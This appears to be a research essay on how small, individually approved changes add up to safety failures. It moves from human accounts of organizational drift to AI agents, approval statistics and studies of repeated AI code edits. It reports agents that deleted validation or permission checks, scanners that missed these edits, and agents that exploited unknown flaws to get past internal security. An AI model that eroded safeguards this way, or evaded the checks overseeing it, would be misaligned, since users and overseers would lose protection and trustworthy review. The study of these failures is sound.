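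One accident can involve all of these processes, but each theory points an investigator to different evidence. In the invented customer-records service, Rasmussen's model would explain the longer sessions, which saved support staff effort, and the shorter log retention, which saved money. Vaughan's would explain how each new alarm threshold became normal. Snook would ask whether the people running the backups and those running the reporting page still had the same idea of what the shared database account could do. Dekker would expect an investigator to find the danger only by looking at all six changes together.

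### How strong the evidence is

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for papers on Vaughan's concept and the related idea of "risk normalization". They found 147 and kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries, 14 of them in healthcare. They identified seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, poorly designed procedures and the absence of bad consequences. They arranged the themes in a cycle in which people deviate from a procedure, nothing bad happens, the risk seems smaller, and they deviate again.

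The papers describe familiar behaviour in very different workplaces. Some clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic had fully worn off, to free the operating room sooner. Some rail journeys had so many caution signals that drivers were always travelling under one, and the signals lost much of their meaning. Eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries discussed people getting used to risk, but only three of the 14 on healthcare did.

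The review is good evidence that researchers in many industries recognize the pattern, but weak evidence that the cycle causes accidents. By the team's count, 21 of the papers used secondary data and seven others were case studies. That leaves only five or six with other kinds of new data (the review's counts add up to 34 papers, not 33). One person coded all the texts, and the team did not grade the studies for quality. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework "preliminary and untested". The search terms also favoured the theory, because a researcher who watched workers cut a corner, reconsider and stop would have had little reason to use the phrase "normalization of deviance".

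A more basic problem is hindsight. Rasmussen noted that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by obeying all of them. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule. Dekker has his own theory of drift, but *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes him making a similar point, that as many deviations may come before a safe outcome as before an accident.

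The cruise ship *Costa Concordia* shows how easily a story of drift can suggest itself. The ship hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio in 2012 after its captain steered close to shore to salute the inhabitants, and 32 people died. Such salutes were so common that the mayor had thanked another captain for an "indispensable tradition". It is tempting to conclude that the company had grown steadily more reckless. But suppose that every salute carried the same 1% risk of an accident. The chance of 50 safe salutes in a row would be

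0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so a long safe record followed by a disaster is exactly what a constant risk could produce. To show drift, an investigator needs evidence that something changed, such as the distance from shore or the standard for an acceptable course.

Vaughan had that kind of evidence. She went through the records in chronological order, one decision at a time, and showed how the standard for acceptable damage changed. She also gave up her first theory when the documents contradicted it. Other studies may be less careful. The blog post *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure* accuses a paper on New Zealand's 2010 Pike River mine disaster of assuming drift from the start and fitting the events to it.

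Like the four cases above, most research on drift starts from accidents, so it leaves out organizations where the same process did no harm. One partial exception in Sedlar and colleagues' review is a 2013 analysis by Dillon and three co-authors, who counted the anomalies NASA reported from mission to mission. The numbers fell in the years before the disasters, and Dillon's team thought staff had probably stopped reporting familiar problems. Successful repairs could also explain some of the decline.

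Other critics object that most local adaptation is useful. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, describes it as "normally a drift to success", in which people learn to handle situations that the rule-writers did not foresee. If he is right, forcing everyone back to the written procedure could make a system less safe. Hollnagel's approach, Safety-II, studies why work usually goes well, and it has its own critics, including Cooper (2020) in *The Emperor has no clothes*. The disagreement about adaptation is smaller than it looks, because the same change can help people do their work and also make a system less safe. In the invented case, the support staff noticed the benefit of longer login sessions every day, while the lost protection would have mattered only if there was a theft.

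Finally, the theory is hard to refute because it treats any failure as evidence of drift, while a system that has not failed may still be drifting. Nobody can tell whether it is without knowing where the boundary is. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) makes a similar complaint about the whole field, that "we have stopped competing empirically", and urges researchers to study everyday work instead of accidents.

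To test the theory of drift fairly, researchers would need to follow many systems from the start, record every change, measure some of their safety margins, and see whether the systems that lose margin go on to have more accidents. Few workplaces keep such records, but software teams come closer because their tools routinely store every edit, including harmless ones, with its date and author. AI agents that maintain software could therefore provide better evidence about drift than the accidents that inspired the theory.

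### What carries over to AI

Rasmussen's cost pressure carries over most clearly. Consider an automated optimizer, a program that tries different settings and keeps whichever scores best. Cost and speed affect its score on every run, but a rare danger almost never does. Suppose that a cheaper setting causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs and the optimizer tries it 1,000 times. The chance that it sees no disaster is

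0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so nine times out of ten the setting looks like a pure saving. People also learn poorly from rare events, but they can worry about an accident they have never seen. A simple optimizer cannot, unless its designers put the danger into the score. As Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

Unlike such an optimizer, an agent built on a language model can reason about a danger that has never appeared in its own logs, because its training data include a great deal about security and past accidents. It is unknown whether the agent would give that danger enough weight during months of routine requests about slow pages, false alarms and storage bills. The human pressure to save effort applies only partly to an agent, which does not get tired but could still favour shortcuts if its computing time is limited.

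Speed makes any such pressure more dangerous. In the calculation above, the system used up its margin after an average of 200 changes. A human team that makes two changes a week would take almost two years to make that many, and in that time an audit, a near miss or a new colleague's questions might reveal the problem. An agent that makes 20 changes a day would take ten days. Speed does not create the pressure, though. If the agent's changes gained as much margin on average as they lost, making them faster would increase the random movement but would not push the system in any direction.

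Copies of one model may also miss the same dangers. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain danger one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only one time in 1,000. If they are copies of one model and always fail on the same cases, all three miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviews add nothing. Real copies probably fall in between, since their instructions differ and their answers vary at random, but using three of them doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent.

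People have this problem too. A NASA manager told Vaughan that he and his colleagues were all engineers, "so by training we think alike". *Drifting into Failure* (Dekker, 2012) gives the example of a formula, published in 2000, for pricing bundles of debt. Traders bought and sold millions of securities based on the single number it produced. A widely used AI model could spread a mistake in the same way, and it would be used for many more kinds of decision.

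NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings over years of successful flights. An AI agent that starts each task without memory of earlier ones cannot become habituated this way, so in principle it considers every warning as if it were the first. However, it also has no memory of the original standard. If it finds an alarm threshold of 110 in a settings file, it may take 110 as normal and judge a request for 200 against that. The existing setting then serves as the precedent, even though no person or program has become less sensitive to risk.

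Fear is the human reason for drifting toward danger that applies least to AI systems. Sedlar and colleagues describe workers who kept quiet because they expected punishment or thought that nobody would act on a warning. One engineer told investigators after the *Challenger* accident that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was not "of that grade structure". An AI agent has no salary or promotion to lose. It may still defer to the person in charge, since developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. It is unknown how often this deference would keep an agent from reporting a slowly growing danger that it had noticed.

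An agent can also record a reason for every change, but records alone don't cure structural secrecy. NASA's engineers had written down why they accepted each case of damage, and Vaughan drew on more than 122,000 pages of the agency's documents. Yet no one at the time read the whole series and saw where it led. A second AI system could read an agent's log from beginning to end, which no busy manager could do, and this may be the most useful difference between human and AI drift. The review would help only if the recorded reasons were the real ones and the second system did not share the first agent's blind spot.

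The human theories also assume that colleagues behave in roughly familiar ways, which may not hold for AI. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, compares the agents to a teammate who uses previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security just to finish a job. He expects worse when companies let agents respond to outages on their own. In his scenario, an agent fails to fix a complicated fault, makes it worse with each attempt, and leaves people to untangle both the fault and the attempted repairs. That scenario is a forecast. The incidents that have already happened look less like drift than like the single dangerous actions that a per-change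 check can catch.

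## How a series of passed checks adds up to a failure

Checking each change separately can give the right answer almost every time and still let a system become unsafe. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't require the habits and pressures that explain drift in human organizations.

### Small risks, many times over

Suppose a check is so good that only one approved change in 1,000 causes serious harm. Few reviewers would object to a change with those odds. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in 1,000 changes is

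1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An agent that makes 20 changes a day would make 1,000 in 50 days. If the risks share a cause, harmful changes tend to come in clusters. This makes it more likely that none of the 1,000 changes is harmful, but the average is still one harmful change per 1,000.

To keep the total chance of harm at 1%, the risk of each change would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and few tests could show a risk that low. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

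The check's own mistakes also accumulate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly edited their own instructions and kept an edit whenever their score on the same 40 arithmetic problems went up. In runs where no large improvement was available, the agents kept 13 to 21 edits each. A separate test on 120 fresh problems found that between 72% and 100% of these edits had not helped. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the strongest lost nothing. All the models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may not lose the same amount. The cause still applies to them, because any score from a small sample varies by chance, and an agent that makes enough attempts will eventually score higher without having improved.

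ZayxShawn's remedy is a test that works like a series of bets. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and tries the old and new instructions on the same problems. When only the new instructions produce the right answer, the program gains half its money. When only the old ones do, it loses half. It accepts the edit once it has 20 units, which takes at least eight wins. If the new instructions are no better, the bets make no money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. With this test, the agents kept fewer than one edit per run. But the 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tried 1,000 worthless edits could accept up to 50 of them on average.

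### Combinations that nobody tests

Fifty changes form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and tests that examine each change by itself cover none of them. Suppose one pair in 1,000 is dangerous. If the pairs are independent, the chance that 50 changes include at least one dangerous pair is

1 − 0.999¹²²⁵ ≈ 0.71.

With 100 changes there are 4,950 pairs, and the chance is over 99%. There are even more groups of three, with 19,600 among just 50 changes.

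Many tests run on the whole system with all earlier changes in place. Such a test can catch a dangerous pair of changes, but only if it makes the system use both at once, as the security test did in the invented customer-records service.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for dangerous pairs of updates to an AI agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools. In its simplest example, one update adds Bob to the group allowed to use a list of bank accounts, and another adds an account to that list. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

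The team ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and each update alone left it able to do its job. Both updates together caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The team also tested 716 groups of three in which each update alone and every pair was safe, and 18 of these groups failed.

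These rates don't show how often ordinary updates clash, since the team used benchmarks designed around security risks and built the pairs differently for each. The groups of three show that testing every pair would not be enough. A safety check on every action the agent took stopped 42 of the 43 pairwise failures but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task. A monitor that checked only the combinations the agent was using missed three and added 20 to 33 seconds.

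### "No worse than the last version"

Tests that compare two versions often allow a small loss, because no finite test can prove that they perform exactly alike. In drug trials, the *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. The problem begins when that drug becomes the standard for judging the next one. If each version may lose up to *ε* compared with the version before it, then after *n* versions the test guarantees only that

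performance of version *n* ≥ performance of the first version − *nε*.

With a margin of two percentage points, ten accepted versions can take accuracy from 90% to 70%. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon studied how bio-creep could affect software that helps diagnose patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a plan agreed in advance, without a new review each time. The three biostatisticians compared automatic rules that such a plan might use.

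They judged each version by its *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it correctly flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update is *acceptable* relative to a reference version if it loses no more than the margin on either measure and improves at least one:

new sensitivity ≥ reference sensitivity − *ε*

new specificity ≥ reference specificity − *ε*

and at least one of the two is higher than in the reference version.

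Nobody knows the true values, so the *acceptability test* estimates them from patient data. It treats the update as unacceptable unless the data are strong evidence that it is acceptable. At the usual 5% error rate, an unacceptable update passes at most one time in 20.

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies, with a margin of 0.05 on both measures. In one simulation, the proposed updates slowly made the software worse. In another, they improved it at first, then alternately worsened and improved it.

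| Policy | What an update must pass | Final specificity, slow decline | Final specificity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 0.712 |
| Reset | A test against the latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | A test against the first version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| BAC | Tests against every approved version, with a limit on expected mistakes | 0.781 | 0.799 |
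| BABR | The same tests, with a limit that rises after proven improvements | 0.782 | 0.799 |

The slow decline used a simple pattern. Each update lost half the margin (0.025) on one measure and gained a quarter of it (0.0125) on the other, and the two measures took turns. A manufacturer could propose such updates in good faith, for example to make the software work with fewer or cheaper measurements. If both measures start at 0.90 and every update is accepted, they change as follows:

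| Accepted updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

Reset allows all 20 updates because each one improves one measure and loses less than 0.05 compared with the previous version. But every two updates lower each measure by 0.0125, so after 20 updates both have fallen by 0.125. A running total of the small losses would show this decline, but Reset doesn't keep one.

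Baseline stops the decline at the second update. Both measures are then 0.8875, which is within the margin, but neither is better than the original 0.90. Even if Baseline did not require an improvement, the margin would have stopped the seventh update, which lowers sensitivity to 0.8375.

This calculation assumes perfect measurement. In the simulation, Reset had to detect gains of 0.0125 in noisy data, so it approved only about ten versions in 200 rounds, and specificity fell by about 0.07 instead of 0.125. Noise slowed the decline, but it would also slow a real improvement of the same size.

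In the rise-and-fall simulation, the fixed reference was the problem. The first version scored about 0.70 on both measures, and the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds. When they began to get worse, they still easily beat the first version, so Baseline kept approving them. It approved about 43 versions in 100 rounds and ended at 0.749. Reset did well here because each declining version was worse on both measures than the one in use, so it failed the requirement to improve. A fixed reference therefore protects only the level of performance the system had when the reference was set. Any improvement after that can be lost completely without a version failing a test.

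### Rationing mistakes

BAC (bad approval count) and BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) compare an update with every version approved so far. These comparisons prevent both a gradual decline from the first version and a drop from the best one. An approval is "bad" if the new version is unacceptable relative to any previously approved version.

The comparisons run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. A bad update should fail at least one of them, so it can be approved only if it wrongly passes that comparison. Its chance of approval is therefore no higher than that comparison's error rate, however long the list is.

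Because the number of updates matters, BAC works with an allowance. In the simulations, it kept the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Testing an update at a 1% error rate uses 0.01 of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If BAC spreads the allowance evenly, it can test each update at an error rate of a little over 1%, whereas Reset and Baseline use 5%.

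A fixed error allowance to cover all future tests would be safer but impractical. Each test would use up part of the allowance and nothing would replenish it, so the error rate allowed for each new test would shrink towards zero, and eventually even good updates would fail. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after alpha, the usual symbol for a test's error rate.

Under BABR, the manufacturer earns another 0.2 of allowance when a version proves better than the previous *benchmark*, with no margin for loss. That version then becomes the new benchmark. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for ordinary approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise switch back and forth between two versions, each acceptable relative to the other, and earn allowance without improving anything.

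This caution has a bigger downside when most updates are good. In a third simulation, the software learned from a growing set of patient data over 40 rounds, and every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.922 with no check, 0.840 under Reset, and 0.825 under BAC and BABR. With checks, patients would have waited longer for the better versions, mostly because updates were tested at all and only slightly because of the stricter error limits.

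### When conditions change

The guarantees of BAC and BABR assume that the patients and the sources of data stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated changes in these, with updates that were better than the current version in some periods but worse on average. BAC approved some of them during their good periods. Over the whole run, the software's average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 without updates.

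The policies also need outcomes that can be measured reasonably soon. In one of the study's examples, the developer of a blood test for early cancer was checking its results against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. But doctors do not diagnose everyone in the same way, and the test result affects which patients they examine. Measurement would be even harder for the customer-records service, where a theft might happen only once in years and might go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

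Feng's follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), dropped the assumption of a stable population. It assumed instead that conditions change by a limited amount at a time, so no version's average error can suddenly jump. Her method also lets the software decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. A hospital might base that penalty on the cost of asking a doctor instead.

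The method runs several approval policies side by side, from one that always declines to predict to one that approves almost everything. After each round it multiplies the weight of each policy by

exp(−*λ* × loss),

where the loss measures how badly the policy's predictions did and *λ* sets how fast the method learns. With *λ* = 1.6, a policy whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's keeps 73% of its relative weight after one round and 4% after ten.

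No simple policy did best in all four of Feng's simulations. Repeated tests worked well in stable conditions and badly when conditions shifted after each approval. The combined method, which chose among 12 policies, matched or beat the best of the four simple policies every time. She also tried it on two real tasks, predicting hospital deaths from the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients and predicting reviewers' ratings from ten years of Yelp reviews. Approving everything did slightly better than the combined method on the hospital data, and repeated tests did slightly better on the reviews. The combined method therefore helps people avoid a poor choice when they don't know in advance which policy will suit their conditions.

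The method has two important limits. First, it needs the correct answer for every case in the monitoring data. Second, it guarantees only that the average loss will not exceed the penalty for declining to predict plus a margin. This can stop software from becoming worse than useless, but it doesn't guarantee that earlier gains will last. If the penalty is 0.10 and the software's average loss is 0.05, the loss could double without breaking the guarantee.

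### Agents that test their own updates

An AI agent that updates itself faces the manufacturer's problem at a much faster pace, and since 2025 several teams have adapted these statistics to it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, name the bio-creep study as a primary antecedent, but their method allows no margin. A new version must prove better than the current one, and a lifetime budget limits the chance of ever accepting one that is not. With a budget of 5%, test number *k* can have an error rate of

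0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. Even an endless series adds up to only 5%.

Comparing each version with the one before it is much safer if each must be better on the same measure, rather than just "no worse". The last version is then certain to be better than the first, which a series of "no worse" results doesn't guarantee.

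The budgeted method requires extra testing and misses some real improvements. In 76.5% of one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a quick screening test let through at least one update that was not an improvement. The budgeted method let through none but used about nine times as many comparisons. On a harder version of the task, which demanded more precise answers, the quick test made no mistakes either, so the extra comparisons gained nothing. Wu and colleagues also calculated how often a test with at most 512 samples would detect a real gain of 0.10. It would do so 29% of the time at a 5% error rate, but less than 5% of the time at the error rate allowed for the tenth test, which is the start of alpha-death.

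In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far such agents can improve. Wu and colleagues add that their guarantee does not cover rare catastrophic losses and fails if the agent can rewrite the program that evaluates it. An accepted update can also change the conditions under which the agent works. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) corrects each test for this effect but does not prove that the combined system is safe.

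Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, reintroduced the margin. They tested two versions of Wu's approach on question-answering and programming tasks. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all runs. Their own method compares each update with the current version and limits the expected share of accepted updates that perform worse by 0.10 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the updates it accepted, 2.78% failed to improve the agent, compared with 45.59% when the agent kept every update that raised its score. Its agents also ended with slightly higher scores on average.

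However, the guarantee permits bio-creep. An update that loses 0.09 does not count as bad, so five in a row could lower a score from 0.90 to 0.45 without using any of the permitted error. The team's formula for the agent's final gain subtracts each of these tolerated losses. The method also allows more error as the number of accepted updates grows. Feng and colleagues avoided this kind of reward because switching between two similar versions can inflate it.

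No such decline appeared in the experiments, where the average fall from an earlier peak never exceeded 0.27 percentage points. But the agents were trying to raise the same score the test measured. Each task had only one score, so the experiments could not reproduce the alternating losses that caused bio-creep under Reset.

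## AI agents that edit code and configurations

Testing for bio-creep requires a numerical measure of performance. Security rarely has one, so researchers who want to know whether AI edits gradually weaken it have to inspect the code after each round of edits. Three teams have done this. Each had a language model write or revise a program or configuration file, then passed the result back for another revision, repeating the process five or ten times.

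### Ten rounds of improvement

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that did security-sensitive jobs, such as checking login tokens and storing passwords. Expert reviewers and static analysis tools, which scan code for known flaws without running it, had found no vulnerabilities in the programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then revised each program ten times, with no human intervention between rounds, under each of four kinds of request: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it.

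The code had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Requests for features produced the most vulnerabilities (158), while requests for speed produced the most critical ones (37). Even requests for better security produced 38, some of them because the model replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions.

In one case, the model was asked only to improve a program's code. The program began with parameterized queries, which keep a user's input separate from the database command. The model removed this protection in round 2 while simplifying the code. In round 4 it started building queries by joining pieces of text, and in round 6 it added a cache that didn't check its input well enough.

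The study's best-known figure is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This is hard to interpret because the programs started with no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The base must be a later round, but the paper does not identify it. The paper also describes the growth as accelerating, although the averages rise by 2.6 and then by only 1.5. The study included no comparison with human programmers, who also introduce flaws when they add features.

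In their statistical appendix, Shukla and colleagues report a clear difference between rounds 1 to 3 and rounds 8 to 10, but no significant difference between any round and the next. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one (a moving reference) would have had no reliable sign that the code was gradually getting worse.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 small Python and Java programs, averaging 124 lines. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four similar kinds of request, producing 96 chains of revisions. According to the static analysis tool Semgrep, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The share was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to improve security. These shares are approximate, because each kind of request should have had the same number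 of chains, but the four shares average 41% rather than 43.7%.

The team then tested three other models and counted only serious vulnerabilities. 10.5% of chains ended worse with OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per chain rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, hardly changed with Claude and fell by 0.13 with DeepSeek. Repeated editing can therefore make some programs less secure without making code less secure on average.

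Almost every single revision looked harmless. With GPT-5-Nano, 96.9% of revisions did not increase the number of serious vulnerabilities. If the other 3.1% occurred independently, the chance of at least one increase in ten rounds would be

1 − 0.969¹⁰ ≈ 0.27.

Only 10.5% of the chains ended worse, so either later revisions removed many of the new flaws or the increases were concentrated in a few chains.

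### What a scanner misses

One remedy is to scan the code after each revision and reject any revision that adds a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues tested this check and several alternatives on GPT-5-Nano. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 review the first and last versions of each program to find weaknesses that the scanner had no rule for.

| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities, by scanner | Chains with more hidden weaknesses, by AI review | Total lines changed |
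|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the instructions | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Model criticizes and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Program must pass its tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner and tests | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full method with protected code | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

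With the scanner in place, no chain got worse by the scanner's count, but more chains had hidden weaknesses than with no protection.

Scanners miss some unsafe edits partly because they search for patterns that they have rules for, and a missing defence often leaves no such pattern. In one case, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and it deleted the function that validated user input. The remaining database queries still had a safe form, so the scanner reported nothing. In another case, the model was asked for speed and replaced the error handling with an empty block that silently discarded errors. In a third, it added a shortcut for administrators that skipped the permission check.

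These blind spots explain why the scanner did not reduce the hidden weaknesses, but not why they increased. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their data give this little support, because the model changed slightly fewer lines with the scanner than without it. The increase could also be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 20 of 96 chains with the scanner and 12 of 96 without it. If the scanner made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one comparison in eight. The evidence that the scanner failed to help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. A team that relied on it would have seen clean scans while its code lost defences.

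The full method reduced the number of chains with more hidden weaknesses to two, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Before each revision, a program lists the parts of the code that security depends on. It recognizes some by name, such as functions that start with "validate", and others by their form, such as code that raises a permission error. It also traces the path from user input to sensitive operations and lists the functions that guard that path. It then adds *invariants*, which are properties that must hold after every change, such as every database query keeping user input separate from the command.

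A revision has to pass the tests and the scanner, stay within a size limit, and still contain every essential item on the list. If the model deletes the validation function, the last check fails even though the scanner finds nothing wrong, because the list records what the code used to contain. The model then receives the reason for the rejection and tries again.

With this protection, the model completed 77.1% of the requested changes, compared with all of them when there were no checks. The method rejected 38.9% of the model's attempts. When the checks were still in place but the model didn't have the lessons from earlier rejections, it completed only 66.2% of the changes.

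The method could also weaken over a longer period. It builds its list from the latest accepted version, so a defence it fails to recognize in time never gets onto the list. The most important entries do not expire, but the system can downgrade an entry from compulsory to advisory if revisions repeatedly violate it and the system eventually accepts the change. This resembles normalization of deviance, because a protection that often gets in the way can stop being compulsory. Ten rounds on small, single-file programs are too few to show whether this would happen. The 2.1% figure also depends on one AI reviewer's judgment, although people confirmed the three cases described above.

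### Cloud configurations: breaking and repairing

Companies often describe their cloud systems in text files, which list the servers, storage and access rights that a tool such as Terraform should create. A model that edits these files changes the system's protections directly. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write Terraform files and then repair them for up to five rounds. After each round, the models received error messages from a syntax checker and Checkov, a security scanner. The data cover 458 tasks under 15 combinations of settings, with 5,968 usable runs.

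On average, the models' repairs improved security. The share of security checks that the files passed rose from 73.2% at the start to 83.4% after four repairs. But in 13.8% of runs, or 3.3% by a stricter count, at least one check that had passed in one round failed in the next.

The two counts differ because one file can describe several resources. Suppose a file defines two encrypted storage areas, and a repair removes the encryption from one. The loose count includes this regression, but the strict count misses it because the encryption check still passes for the other storage area. The loose count can also include regressions that did not happen. If one access policy passes a check and another fails it, and neither changes in the next round, the check appears among the passes before and among the failures after, so the loose count includes it as a regression. The true rate therefore probably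 lies between 3.3% and 13.8%.

Both rates are shares of all runs, including those that ended without a repair the scanner could compare. Among the 4,440 pairs of consecutive rounds where both rounds had scanner results, 24.8% had a regression by the loose count and 5.2% by the strict count.

Many of the regressions did not last. Under the loose count, 36.6% were fixed later in the same run, usually in the next round, and under the strict count 44.0% were. This suggests that AI edits don't move a system steadily toward danger, but more than half of the broken checks stayed broken by either count. Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of runs had a check that switched back and forth between passing and failing. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.8% from the regression count, since such a check must have gone from passing to failing. The larger figure may include changes across rounds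 with no scanner result, which the regression count leaves out.

The most common cause of regressions was restructuring, in which the model added, removed or renamed whole resources while fixing something else. It accounted for 79% of the transitions that had a regression under the loose count. Rounds with a regression changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 in the others. The models received a list of current errors but not of the checks they had already passed and needed to keep passing.

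Earlier studies of such repair loops had missed these losses because they reported the best score so far, which can never fall. Suppose that five successive versions pass 70%, 80%, 75%, 85% and 78% of the checks. The best score so far is then 70%, 80%, 80%, 85% and 85%. This is a fair measure if the company goes back and installs the fourth version, but if the fifth is running, the company's code passes 78% of the checks.

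A rising score can also hide the loss of something important. A file that goes from 24 passed checks to 25 may have gained two minor checks and lost encryption. Someone has to compare the checks one by one to notice this.

Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, because the average pass rate then levels off and falls to 82.6% in the fifth round. The fall is only weak evidence that later repairs do damage, because runs that passed every check ended early, leaving a smaller and probably harder set of files in the later averages. The team ran each combination once, and both models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may make smaller edits and keep more of what already works.

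### Longer projects with newer agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 test stronger agents on projects where each task builds on the agent's own earlier work. They measure whether the software works and how well it is built, but provide little direct evidence about security.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as a series of 98 tasks, some of which depend on others. Of the 12 models tested, the best scored over 80% on isolated tasks, but none scored above 38% when it had to continue from its own code. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids breaking existing functionality.

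Agents kept adding working features at a steady rate, but they did not prevent regressions, and errors accumulated faster than the agents fixed them. Bugs in early tasks spread to later tasks that depended on them, until progress stalled. A manager who counted only new features would have seen steady progress for much of this time. Deng and colleagues found that agents lasted longer if they explored the existing code and tested their work carefully.

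*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing programs from scratch and then extending them in stages. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and each agent saw the new requirements but not the tests. None of the 15 agents solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Those tests include tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. When only the tests for the current stage counted, the figure was 28.1%.

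Error handling in the agents' programs declined faster than ordinary functions did. From the start of the problems to the end, the pass rate fell from 80.1% to 62.2% on error-handling tests and from 62.7% to 57.7% on tests of ordinary functions. Later stages may simply be harder, but a user who tried only the ordinary functions would have noticed little of the decline.

The benchmark also measures *structural erosion*, the tendency of a program's complexity to collect in a few large, tangled functions. Each function gets a weight:

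weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 120. Five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined weight of 100. A program made up of these six functions has an erosion score of 120/220, or about 55%.

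Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches to it. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents with 473 open-source projects, where erosion rose in 53% of cases. The average erosion score was 0.68 for the agents' code and 0.34 for the projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. The comparison of growth rates is rough because an agent's step added a whole feature to a new program, while many of the projects were already mature.

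Instructions to avoid bloated code helped mainly at the start. They lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% in three OpenAI models, but the code usually still deteriorated from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4's code improved as the problems progressed. In the simple model of drift described earlier, these instructions increase the starting margin but don't change the average loss per step. The agents also passed slightly fewer stages with these instructions.

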